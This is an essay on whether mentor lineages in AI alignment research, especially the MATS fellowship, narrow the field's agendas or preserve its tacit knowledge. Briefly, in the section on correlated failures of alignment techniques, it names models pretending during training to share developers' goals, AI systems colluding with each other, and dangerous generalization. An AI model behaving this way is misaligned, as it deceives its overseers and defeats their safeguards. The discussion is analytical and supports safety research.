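# Do mentor lineages narrow or stabilize alignment research?

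## How mentors shape what newcomers to alignment work on

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, and how to notice and limit the damage when they don't. Interpretability researchers study how a model computes its answers. Control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a model has bad aims. Others build evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A smaller group works on agent foundations, the mathematics and philosophy of what it means to have goals and act on them.

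Within these areas, people pursue agendas. An agenda is a line of research with its own problem and methods and, unlike a topic, an account of how success would make AI safer. For example, two groups that took trainees in the summer of 2026 both study the workings of neural networks but have different agendas. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, wants a systematic theory that explains a network's behaviour mechanistically. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda picks problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI and uses whatever tool works on today's models, including reading what a model writes as it reasons. The field's research portfolio is the way its people and effort are divided among agendas at a given time.

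Newcomers often first meet these agendas in an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, runs courses in technical AI safety and AI governance. The next step is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London, where fellows do ten to twelve weeks of full-time research under a mentor. MATS (2026) describes its ideal applicant as someone who knows the field about as well as a graduate of a BlueDot course. About three quarters of fellows then stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which requires their mentor's endorsement. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency and security, but the figure doesn't show how many would have done so without the programme.

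Some alumni go on to mentor others. This creates lineages, which are chains of mentors and mentees who pass on methods and assumptions.

### The chain of trust

MATS has published an unusually full account of how it decides which mentors get trainees, a procedure it calls a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose scholars (the programme's older word for its fellows), and scholars often choose their projects. The staff are not experts in every branch of the field, so they rely on the judgement of people who are, and they keep some oversight at each step.

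For the Winter 2024-25 MATS cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. They asked for a total of 223 scholars, nearly three times the 80 that MATS expected to take, so somebody had to decide whose research agendas would get scholars.

Twelve advisors did most of that job. Staff had listed about 100 candidates, invited about 30 of them, and ended up with the 12 who had time. The advisors came from safety non-profits, the safety teams of large AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in several fields. Six did control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), six did some kind of interpretability, and one did agent foundations. Each advisor could score an applicant from 1 to 10, recommend a minimum and an ideal number of scholars, state their confidence and declare any conflict of interest. The median application got four ratings.

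Advisors mostly rated people in their own areas. This is a sensible way to tell a good interpretability proposal from a poor one, but it is less useful for deciding whether interpretability should have more people than agent foundations, because few raters in either area would have been comparing the two.

MATS generally accepted mentor applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, in part because it suspected that its sample of advisors still had biases. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. The procedure therefore includes a way to limit concentration, but its use is discretionary. MATS sets no quota for diversity and doesn't report how many mentors it accepted this way. It accepted 38 mentors in total, and their mix of research areas differed somewhat from that of the applicants.

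MATS based the number of scholars per mentor on the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, on ratings from former scholars and from the staff who manage research projects. It accepted one person who applied after the numbers were supposed to be final, because that person was very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them, so staff gave the places to other mentors and to a waiting list. The cohort finished with 77 scholars, three short of the target.

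A reader of the account objected that totals by field and employer were not enough for outsiders to audit the chain, and asked for names. MATS first defended anonymity by analogy with peer review, then named ten of the twelve advisors. The list shows how quickly a trainee can become a gatekeeper. One of the ten, Marius Hobbhahn, had been a MATS scholar only two years earlier, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, who now leads a team at the AI company Anthropic. Neel Nanda, another of the ten, has supervised about 60 MATS scholars. Advisors had to flag conflicts of interest, and staff ignored any ratings advisors gave themselves. These rules address self-interest, but not an advisor's sincere belief that their own kind of work is the most promising. The same ten, along with five people not on the earlier list, advised on the Summer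 2025 cohort, for which 115 people applied to mentor.

### What changed in 2026

In earlier MATS cohorts, each stream, a group of trainees under one or sometimes several mentors, reviewed its own applicants. In Summer 2026, for which MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, a central review came first. The fullest description of this change is an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), and the programme's public pages confirm its outline. For the autumn round, MATS describes a central review before streams run their own evaluations. For Winter 2027, it describes central assessments, then matching that uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings.

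MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the exact numbers for the summer. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screen by a large language model and 804 reached the streams. The streams ranked 189 of those, and 126 people received offers. Three cohorts earlier, in Winter 2024-25, there were 878 applicants.

In the largest track, for empirical research, the central score is a weighted sum:

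score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Language models grade the parts. Before the parts are added, a multiplier adjusts the research-skills term for relevance. It is 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the streams that interest them, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. With full marks for everything, an applicant from a stream's own subfield scores 1.00, while one from a distant field scores 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.80. This adjustment is reasonable for a programme that wants results in twelve weeks, but it also favours people who already do the streams' kind of work, before any mentor has seen their application.

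How much the tilt matters is unclear, because application data predict performance poorly. Across three earlier cohorts, MATS found that application features explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations of their fellows. Those evaluations did not visibly improve when the programme moved partway to central review in the previous cohort. Mentors also still make the final decision on whom they take.

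Applicants also have a say. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer for Summer 2026, 40 joined the stream they had ranked first and 66 joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Many fellows therefore arrive already wanting to work on their mentor's agenda. When a mentor and a former mentee work on the same thing, the mentee may have picked the mentor because they were already interested in it.

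### Who picks the project

The MATS stream descriptions for Summer 2026 show that "scholars often choose" covers a range of arrangements. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows choose how to pursue it. The mentor of a control stream proposes several projects and also lets fellows pitch their own. In one agent foundations stream, the mentor explains the current state of the research, hears what interests the fellows, and tries to settle on a topic by the second week. The Alignment Research Center decides with each fellow what to work on, based on its research goals and the fellow's preferences.

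The most elaborate arrangement is the "megastream", a coalition of mentors with a shared application. At the start, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organizations pitch projects, and fellows can pitch too. Fellows try ideas out for about a week before submitting preferences, and from the second week each has an assigned project. Whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its milestones.

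In nearly all of these cases, fellows choose their work within an agenda that existed before they arrived. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes a stream as having a research agenda at its centre, with mentors guiding fellows through related projects. The most consequential choice is which stream to join. Supervision after that can be light. The programme promises at least one hour a week with a mentor, and mentors vary widely in how directive they are. MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy by the extension, which makes up about 60% of their time in the programme. Mentors therefore have the most influence over the choice of problem at the beginning, and the need for an endorsement gives them further influence a few months later.

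Company programmes use much the same model. In Anthropic's fellowship, researchers pitch ideas and fellows choose among them. The company has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows have joined it. This autumn, Anthropic (2026) opened applications for a newer residency for established scientists and engineers, which also pairs each resident with a mentor and a problem that the company's researchers have outlined.

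Researchers can work outside a mentor's agenda, but these opportunities are open to fewer people, mostly those with experience. MATS (2026) has launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year who already have a substantial body of work. One of its tracks accepts only people founding a new agenda or organization.

Because projects follow agendas so closely, lists of fellowship projects are a fair indication of what senior researchers care about. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp to see which areas the field is choosing to train its next researchers in.

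### What "narrow" and "stabilize" mean

One worry about mentor lineages is that they could leave the field with fewer research agendas. Mentors with large streams train many successors and researchers without streams train none, so over several cohorts some lines of work could grow while others die out.

The other worry is about shared assumptions, and it can hold even if the number of agendas never falls. Suppose a field has ten agendas, from testing models before release to monitoring them afterwards, and all ten assume that a model's written reasoning is a fair record of how it reached its decision. If that assumption is false, all ten have the same flaw. A field is a monoculture if most of its researchers share the same methods or assumptions, however many projects it has. Mistakes that people make because they share an assumption are called correlated errors. Lineages could spread such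 assumptions through deference, which means adopting a view because a more experienced person holds it, without checking the reasons. But agreement alone does not prove deference, since a mentor and a mentee may both believe something because the evidence for it is good.

"Stabilize" is ambiguous too. It can mean that agendas survive turnover, with former trainees carrying on a line of work after its founders change jobs. It can also mean that results build on each other, so that later researchers use earlier findings and tools instead of starting again. An agenda can have the first kind of stability without the second if it attracts new trainees every year but they write papers that nobody uses. Results don't always need a lineage to accumulate. Joseph Bloom, a former mentee of Nanda's, wrote SAE Lens, an interpretability software package that people can build on without meeting him. Tacit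 knowledge is harder to pass on, because it consists of skill and judgement that people learn by working beside someone who has them and can hardly get from texts.

One mentor's trainees can both reinforce existing work and start something new, so real lineages are hard to sort into good and bad kinds. Four of the alumni whom MATS profiles trained under Hubinger. Johannes Treutlein now works on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, where Hubinger leads a team on that subject. Nina Panickssery also joined Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an alignment organization in London. While in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, Jesse Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training. That interest led to a separate agenda, developmental interpretability, and to Timaeus, an organization that pursues it. MATS chose these people to advertise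 the programme, so their careers don't show what the typical fellow goes on to do.

A single lineage can also narrow and stabilize research through the same teaching. If a mentor teaches good experimental habits along with an untested belief about how dangerous AI systems will behave, the trainees' work becomes more cumulative and their mistakes become more alike.

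## The case that lineages narrow the field

People who worry about mentor lineages have a four-step process in mind. First, a small number of mentors decide which agendas newcomers can join. Second, the newcomers pick up their mentors' assumptions along with their skills. Third, those who produce results quickly get funding and jobs, while many of the others leave. Fourth, the ones who stay become the next mentors. Even if everyone acts in good faith, several rounds of this could leave the field with a few large agendas and a set of beliefs that hardly anyone has checked.

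This argument draws on several writers, most of whom were discussing funding, recruitment or company strategy. Mentoring is only part of what they describe, so their evidence is often stronger for the worry that the field is narrowing than for the claim that mentors are to blame.

### Few mentors, few agendas

Mentors can each supervise only so many people, usually on problems they already know. The 38 mentors in the Winter 2024-25 MATS cohort therefore limited what its 77 scholars could work on. The scholars probably had fewer than 38 agendas to choose from, since several mentors can share one. Someone whose idea interests no mentor has to find money and advice elsewhere.

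The alternatives may not be very different. A close-knit group of donors funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, including MATS, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The most prominent, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and many are friends or partners. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that taking on someone familiar is much easier than assessing a stranger. The article concludes that research is concentrated in a few clusters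 when it should be more diversified.

Its main example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the recent surge of interest to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that demand from students who needed advisors had pushed some academics into the subject. A popular agenda can therefore gain supervisors who would not otherwise have chosen it, which makes it easier for later students to join. Even so, Google DeepMind announced in the week the article appeared that it was pulling back from some of its own work in the area.

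### What trainees absorb

A trainee with twelve weeks to finish a project cannot check every assumption behind it. The mentor will usually have decided which danger matters most, which current models can stand in for future ones, and what would count as a good result. It is reasonable to start by trusting these decisions. The risk is that a trainee who finds within days that the mentor's advice on running experiments works will also trust the mentor's belief about how a superhuman system would behave, which the trainee may never see tested.

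Shazeda Ahmed, a postdoctoral fellow at UCLA, has studied how such beliefs spread through AI safety as a whole. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) outlines a talk in which Ahmed warned of an "epistemic monoculture". Ahmed describes people in AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning roughly that they share values and ways of producing knowledge. The community is founded on ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and four activities reinforce each other within it: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research itself, and prize competitions. Ahmed has since been interviewing people who work on alignment, and the talk included preliminary findings.

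*Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, a summary from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports that Ahmed acknowledged at an earlier Stanford workshop that overlapping beliefs had made the community very effective at building its field and spreading information. The summary adds that this overlap risks shutting out people outside the in-group. Ahmed's four activities do not include supervision, though. A newcomer could absorb the same assumptions by reading the forums and following the career advice, without ever having a mentor, so closing every fellowship might change less than critics of lineages expect.

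Publication records also point to insularity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics and finds 83.1% homophily, meaning that most links are between work of the same kind. Few papers bridge the two. This is good evidence that safety researchers miss ideas from a neighbouring field, but it doesn't show how much they differ among themselves.

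Interviews suggest that safety researchers' views differ a fair amount. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the safety community should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think. Some researchers also had their own views when they entered the field. One who later worked at OpenAI has described starting safety work before reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's influential book on the subject, and despite disliking the approach of the field's founders.

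These replies weaken the claim that everyone in the field thinks alike. They don't fully resolve the worry about shared assumptions, because people who disagree about the most likely catastrophe may still rely on the same method for detecting it. Seventeen experts are also a small sample, and experts have had longer than trainees to form their own opinions.

### Visible results decide who stays

The best-known account of the third step is *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a forum post by the alignment theorist John Wentworth, who called it a postmortem. Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In his view, they work on easy problems when they should work on ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given and tries to explain how it came about.

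Most of the answer is a model of how researchers are selected. Alice and Bob are new computer science graduates who enter MATS or a similar programme, or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she understands much better why this is hard, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In the same time he gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is producing something, but it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not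 those problems are valuable.

The model is persuasive because everyone in it behaves sensibly. Alice is right to stop, and dropping a project without results is a normal part of a funder's job. Lineages would add a further effect, because Bob can go on to supervise his own trainees, but Alice has left, and nobody starts from what she learned about why the harder problem is hard.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, and that individual newcomers also flinch from hard problems. A third character, Carol, glimpses the core difficulty in Alice's problem, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. She may tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, but Wentworth believes that most often she just doesn't think about it, because the people around her act as though her work is useful. Wentworth traces this to recruitment through effective altruism's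 student groups, which bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. In Wentworth's experience, people need about as much ability and technical knowledge as a physics postdoc to make progress on the hard problems. Wentworth proposes recruiting such people and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field, which would in effect start new lineages.

A physics PhD student close to that description replied in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*. The student wanted to contribute but had no project in mind, and saw no way in except to look for something interesting in MATS and apply. The student feared that this would be a good way to end up doing streetlight research.

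Other readers disagreed with much of the post. The most direct reply came from a reader who reviewed it about a year later and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization of tractable problems, since effort spent where nobody can make progress is wasted. Wentworth says in the post that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, so the model can explain why people cluster on certain work but cannot show that the work is worthless. To argue that it is, Wentworth relies on earlier essays about particular research plans. One commenter objected to this part, arguing that the known theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge don't rule out an imperfect combination of methods that works. If so, Bob may be making real progress, and Alice may have stopped at the first obstacle.

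The same reviewer said, without giving figures, that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. This objection matters more for the recruitment story than for the selection model, since a team of physicists on short grants would also be under pressure to produce something quickly.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, pointed out that most work in any field is weak and that fields progress anyway. Wentworth accepted this but said the problem in alignment is that the weak work is also the most popular. Gao answered that language modeling had progressed even though the wrong ideas were popular. For a long time, researchers looked down on simply making models bigger because it was not novel, and they paid little attention to the papers that now look most important. Gao thought interpretability might be in a similar position, but that nobody could tell yet.

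Wentworth replied that interpretability has its share of poor work, but conceded that the pressures on it don't seem too bad and that, with about ten times as much time as we seem to have, it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. Half of the advisors who chose mentors for MATS in Winter 2024-25 worked on some kind of interpretability. So the sharpest critic of the field's direction has a fairly good opinion of one of the main areas into which mentors lead newcomers, and mainly objects that it is too slow.

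Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) 25 years ago, and it pioneered agent foundations. Another commenter, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported, said that when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. The commenter added that MIRI had been something of an echo chamber and had engaged too little with earlier research, so a lineage outside the mainstream can have the same faults.

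### How small advantages compound

The fourth step turns a modest advantage into a large one. Suppose two agendas start with one mentor each. In every cycle, the number of mentors triples for the first agenda and doubles for the second.

| Cycle | First agenda | Second agenda | First agenda's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 77% |
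| 4 | 81 | 16 | 84% |

After four cycles, the first agenda has 81 of the 97 mentors. The second has grown from one mentor to 16, but a newcomer who picks a mentor at random now has about a one in six chance of hearing about it. Marius Hobbhahn went from MATS scholar to MATS advisor in about two years, and at that pace four cycles would take about eight years.

The example assumes that growth rates never change, that no mentor leaves or switches agenda, and that nobody enters from outside. It also assumes that programmes and funders don't help the smaller agenda, as MATS sometimes does for neglected areas. A limit on the total number of mentors would not change the shares if it cut both agendas in proportion, since only the ratio between the growth rates matters.

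Movement between agendas makes more difference. If a tenth of the mentors on each side switched to the other agenda at the end of every cycle, the first agenda would have 71% after four cycles and would level off at about 76%, never taking over completely. The case for worry is therefore strongest where people rarely change agendas after training.

The table also doesn't show why the first agenda grows faster. If its work is better, the field is putting people where they are most useful. Wentworth's model gives a reason to doubt this, because an agenda that yields publishable results in twelve weeks would grow faster than one that needs three years, even if the slower one mattered more.

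### Why shared assumptions are costly

Concentration would be less dangerous if the remaining agendas were likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose that the field has ten agendas, that each has a 10% chance of success, and that one success is enough. If the agendas are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Now suppose that all ten need the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda works with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one works falls to

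0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%.

The average number of successes is one in both cases. With the shared assumption, however, successes tend to occur together, and a second success adds nothing if one is enough. Adding agendas would not solve this. Twenty independent agendas would have an 88% chance of at least one success, while twenty that shared the assumption would have a 49% chance, and adding more could never raise that above 50%. These numbers are made up, and the real loss depends partly on whether an assumption is shared within one lineage or across all of them.

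Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for this kind of overlap in actual alignment techniques. They start from defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that one can fail without causing disaster. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once in one case in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail at once 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

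They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, such as weaker performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly;
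- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours what they like | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI system does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 | 0 |
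| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | 2 | 0 |

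The first three techniques take the fewest resources to use, but five of the seven conditions would make all three fail. Combining them therefore adds little protection. By contrast, debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalization, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails together with the rest.

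The two authors call their analysis exploratory, and the counts rest on their judgement. Some of the judgements could easily go the other way. They say, for instance, that systems trained by iterated amplification might deceive or collude, which would raise that technique's count from two to four. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, which might catch failures that all seven techniques miss.

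Dung and Mai trace the weaknesses that the three cheap techniques share largely to the standard way of building language models, in which developers train on large amounts of text, then on examples, and then on human feedback. Anyone who wants to make such models safer has to work with that method, whoever their mentor was. Mentors may still add to the problem if they offer mostly projects on these techniques, but a field without mentors would have many of the same weaknesses.

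Shared mistakes also last longer if nobody outside the group checks the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations in substance, which shows that the researchers were willing to admit weaknesses they could see, but an assumption that all of one's colleagues share is harder to notice.

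### A strategy that many people shared

One proposed historical example of correlated error comes from *What just happened?* (2026), in which Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers set out to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and ended up doing a great deal to advance capabilities. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and tells part of this history from memory.

In Ngo's account, researchers increasingly justified projects by their expected consequences. These arguments are easy to misuse, because the future could go in so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which their project helps. Colleagues rarely objected because they were afraid to criticize powerful people in public and tended to assume good intentions. Ngo applies the term "pragmatic alignment" to everyone who made or accepted these arguments and almost never objected when others misused them.

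Paul Christiano argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic AGI", meaning human-level AI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and he expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did. Ngo thinks events have vindicated both views. But Christiano worked at OpenAI on projects that others there were pursuing for very different reasons, and he did not criticize the company publicly while there. People then took his good predictions as evidence for OpenAI's overall strategy. This kind of deference is particularly tempting because he had been right about something important.

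Ngo's clearest example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. John Schulman, who led the work, presented it as alignment research, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

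An argument about overhangs also spread widely. An overhang is unused room for rapid progress, such as computing power that nobody is using yet. Some safety researchers argued that using up this room early would make later progress slower and less dangerous. Ngo objects that people applied the argument to whichever input they wanted to speed up, from algorithms to investment, and each time assumed that something else would hold progress back. Taken together, their arguments left almost nothing that could hold it back.

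Christiano has argued that human feedback was not very important to ChatGPT and that training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the outputs of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger.

Readers of Ngo's series have also questioned what the history proves. Capabilities may have been easier to advance than alignment, and drawing attention to powerful AI was perhaps bound to make some people race to build it. In that case, no realistic strategy would have done much better. Others think the world is safer with a leading AI company that worries about AI takeover than it would have been without one. Ngo argues that neither people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend nor a community that fails to hold them to account should have great power, but does not claim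 to be confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

The history is mixed evidence about lineages. Most of the influence in it came from employers, friends and admired colleagues, and little came from formal mentoring. Christiano also broke with the views of the field's founder and persuaded many others to do the same, which would have been difficult in a closed lineage. Yet Ngo recalls strongly downvoting a forum post that touched on criticism of AI companies, apparently out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. A trainee who needs a mentor's endorsement may well feel more of that pressure than an established researcher like Ngo.

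It is also unclear whether the people outside the pragmatic camp had better judgement. As Ngo understands it, MIRI's researchers intended to build AGI themselves because they thought nobody could make prosaic AGI safe. A field with more people from that tradition would have made different mistakes, although in the ten-agenda example, making different mistakes raises the chance that something works.

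## The case that lineages preserve knowledge and build depth

Defenders of mentor lineages start from the fact that experts know more than they can put into words. If the most useful knowledge in alignment research is of this kind, a newcomer could read every paper and still lack it, and an agenda's methods would be lost if all its researchers left. Defenders add that hard problems need people who stay with them for years, and that a lineage is one of the few arrangements that can keep work on a problem going after a single researcher loses patience with it.

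### Knowledge that people cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that people can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, or while holding a completely wrong theory of it. He explained that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without focusing on them. Switching attention to the parts spoils the performance, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball.

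Polanyi thought that expert judgement has the same structure. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but this knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. A specialist needs many years of practice to classify new insect specimens.

In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi argued that an art is lost altogether if nobody practises it for a generation. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a commentary on his work, quotes the main passages. In his account, an apprentice learns the rules of an art by watching a master, including some that the master follows without knowing it. The apprentice can absorb these hidden rules only by imitating the master uncritically, at least to that extent. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes his line, "To learn by example is to submit to authority." If he was right, some of the deference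 that worries critics of lineages is necessary for passing on the skill.

It is less clear whether tacit knowledge has to stay tacit. LSE distinguishes a weak reading of Polanyi, in which people can follow rules without being able to state them, from a strong one, in which nobody could ever state them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if people know how to do something, there must be an answer to the question of how to do it, even if they can't give that answer themselves. The defence of lineages needs only the weak reading. Someone may eventually write a good manual for alignment research, but until then newcomers have to learn from people.

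### The laser that nobody could build from papers

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how technical knowledge spread by following British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). The hard part was sending an even electrical discharge through the gas without causing an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first managed it in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

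Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged people with one. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced involved someone moving for a long period. Twice, people tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

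In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Someone who had been to another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

A shared lineage also helped a skill spread from the United States to Scotland. The one Scottish laboratory in the study got its information from American scientists, some of whom had earned their doctorates in the same group and under the same supervisor eight or ten years earlier. A member of the laboratory told Collins that they were "still one of our family".

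*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a second case, in which Western physicists first repeated some Russian measurements of sapphire in 1999, about 20 years after the originals. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

The laser study supports learning from people, but gives less support to learning from only one person. The laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible to do. Yet a different British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes shaped roughly using templates and a file, and an American laboratory had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation could have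 saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A mentor can sincerely pass on a pointless requirement, and a trainee who knows only that mentor has no way to find out that it is pointless.

Some of the knowledge missing from the papers was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done something but never lets anyone else do it, and British universities withheld information from their rivals. Collins said the field he had chosen suited his argument unusually well because it was new and experimental. Alignment researchers often publish their code, which removes some of these obstacles.

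The biggest difference is that a laser either works or doesn't, so the British laboratories could tell when they had learned the skill. Alignment trainees can test a mentor's experimental advice in much the same way, but they can't test the mentor's beliefs about superhuman systems. We should therefore expect lineages to preserve experimental skill better than good strategic judgement.

### What is tacit in alignment research

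Alignment researchers usually call the tacit part of their work "research taste". In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda defines it broadly, as the intuitions and judgement behind every decision that has no obvious right answer. Choosing a problem is the most visible of these decisions. Others include whether to give up on a line of inquiry, and whether a surprising result is a real insight or an artefact of how the experiment was done.

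Suppose a researcher finds a pattern inside a model that appears whenever the model makes a false statement. This could be a first step towards a lie detector, but if the false statements in the test happened to be longer than the true ones, the pattern might only track length. A textbook can describe this kind of mistake in general, but it can't list every form the mistake might take. Nanda describes having a beautiful hypothesis that somehow feels unstable, looking for the source of that feeling, and designing an experiment to test the weak point.

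Nanda thinks research taste is learned rather than innate, and he compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data. People improve quickly at tasks like designing a specific experiment or debugging code because they often find out within minutes or days whether they were right. It may take months or years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, so someone who finishes two projects a year gets about two lessons a year in choosing them. A mentor speeds this up by judging the choice in advance. Nanda advises trainees to predict what their mentor will say, look closely at any surprise, and repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words until they have it right.

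Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, recommends something similar in *Research Taste Exercises*. Trainees write down a list of research ideas and ask a mentor they respect to rate them. Olah says this feedback is generally worse than the feedback from carrying out an idea, but trainees can get orders of magnitude more of it. The exercise teaches the mentor's taste, so it helps only to the extent that the mentor's taste is good.

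Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has mentored at MATS, gives evidence on both sides. Garriga-Alonso's *Two rules for good research taste* calls taste tacit knowledge that people can't effectively pass on without direct experience. But Garriga-Alonso also spent years on Bayesian machine learning, which represents uncertainty with probabilities, before understanding why it would never work. Garriga-Alonso felt that the professors and postdocs nearby must have known this and had said nothing. Leaving the area would have been the most useful judgement to learn, and years among experienced people had not taught it.

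Experienced researchers' tastes also conflict. Garriga-Alonso is suspicious of singular learning theory, the mathematics behind much of Timaeus's work, but is somewhat reassured that the people running Timaeus are wary of its appeal. People trained by Garriga-Alonso and people trained at Timaeus could learn opposite lessons about the same agenda, and at least one group would be wrong.

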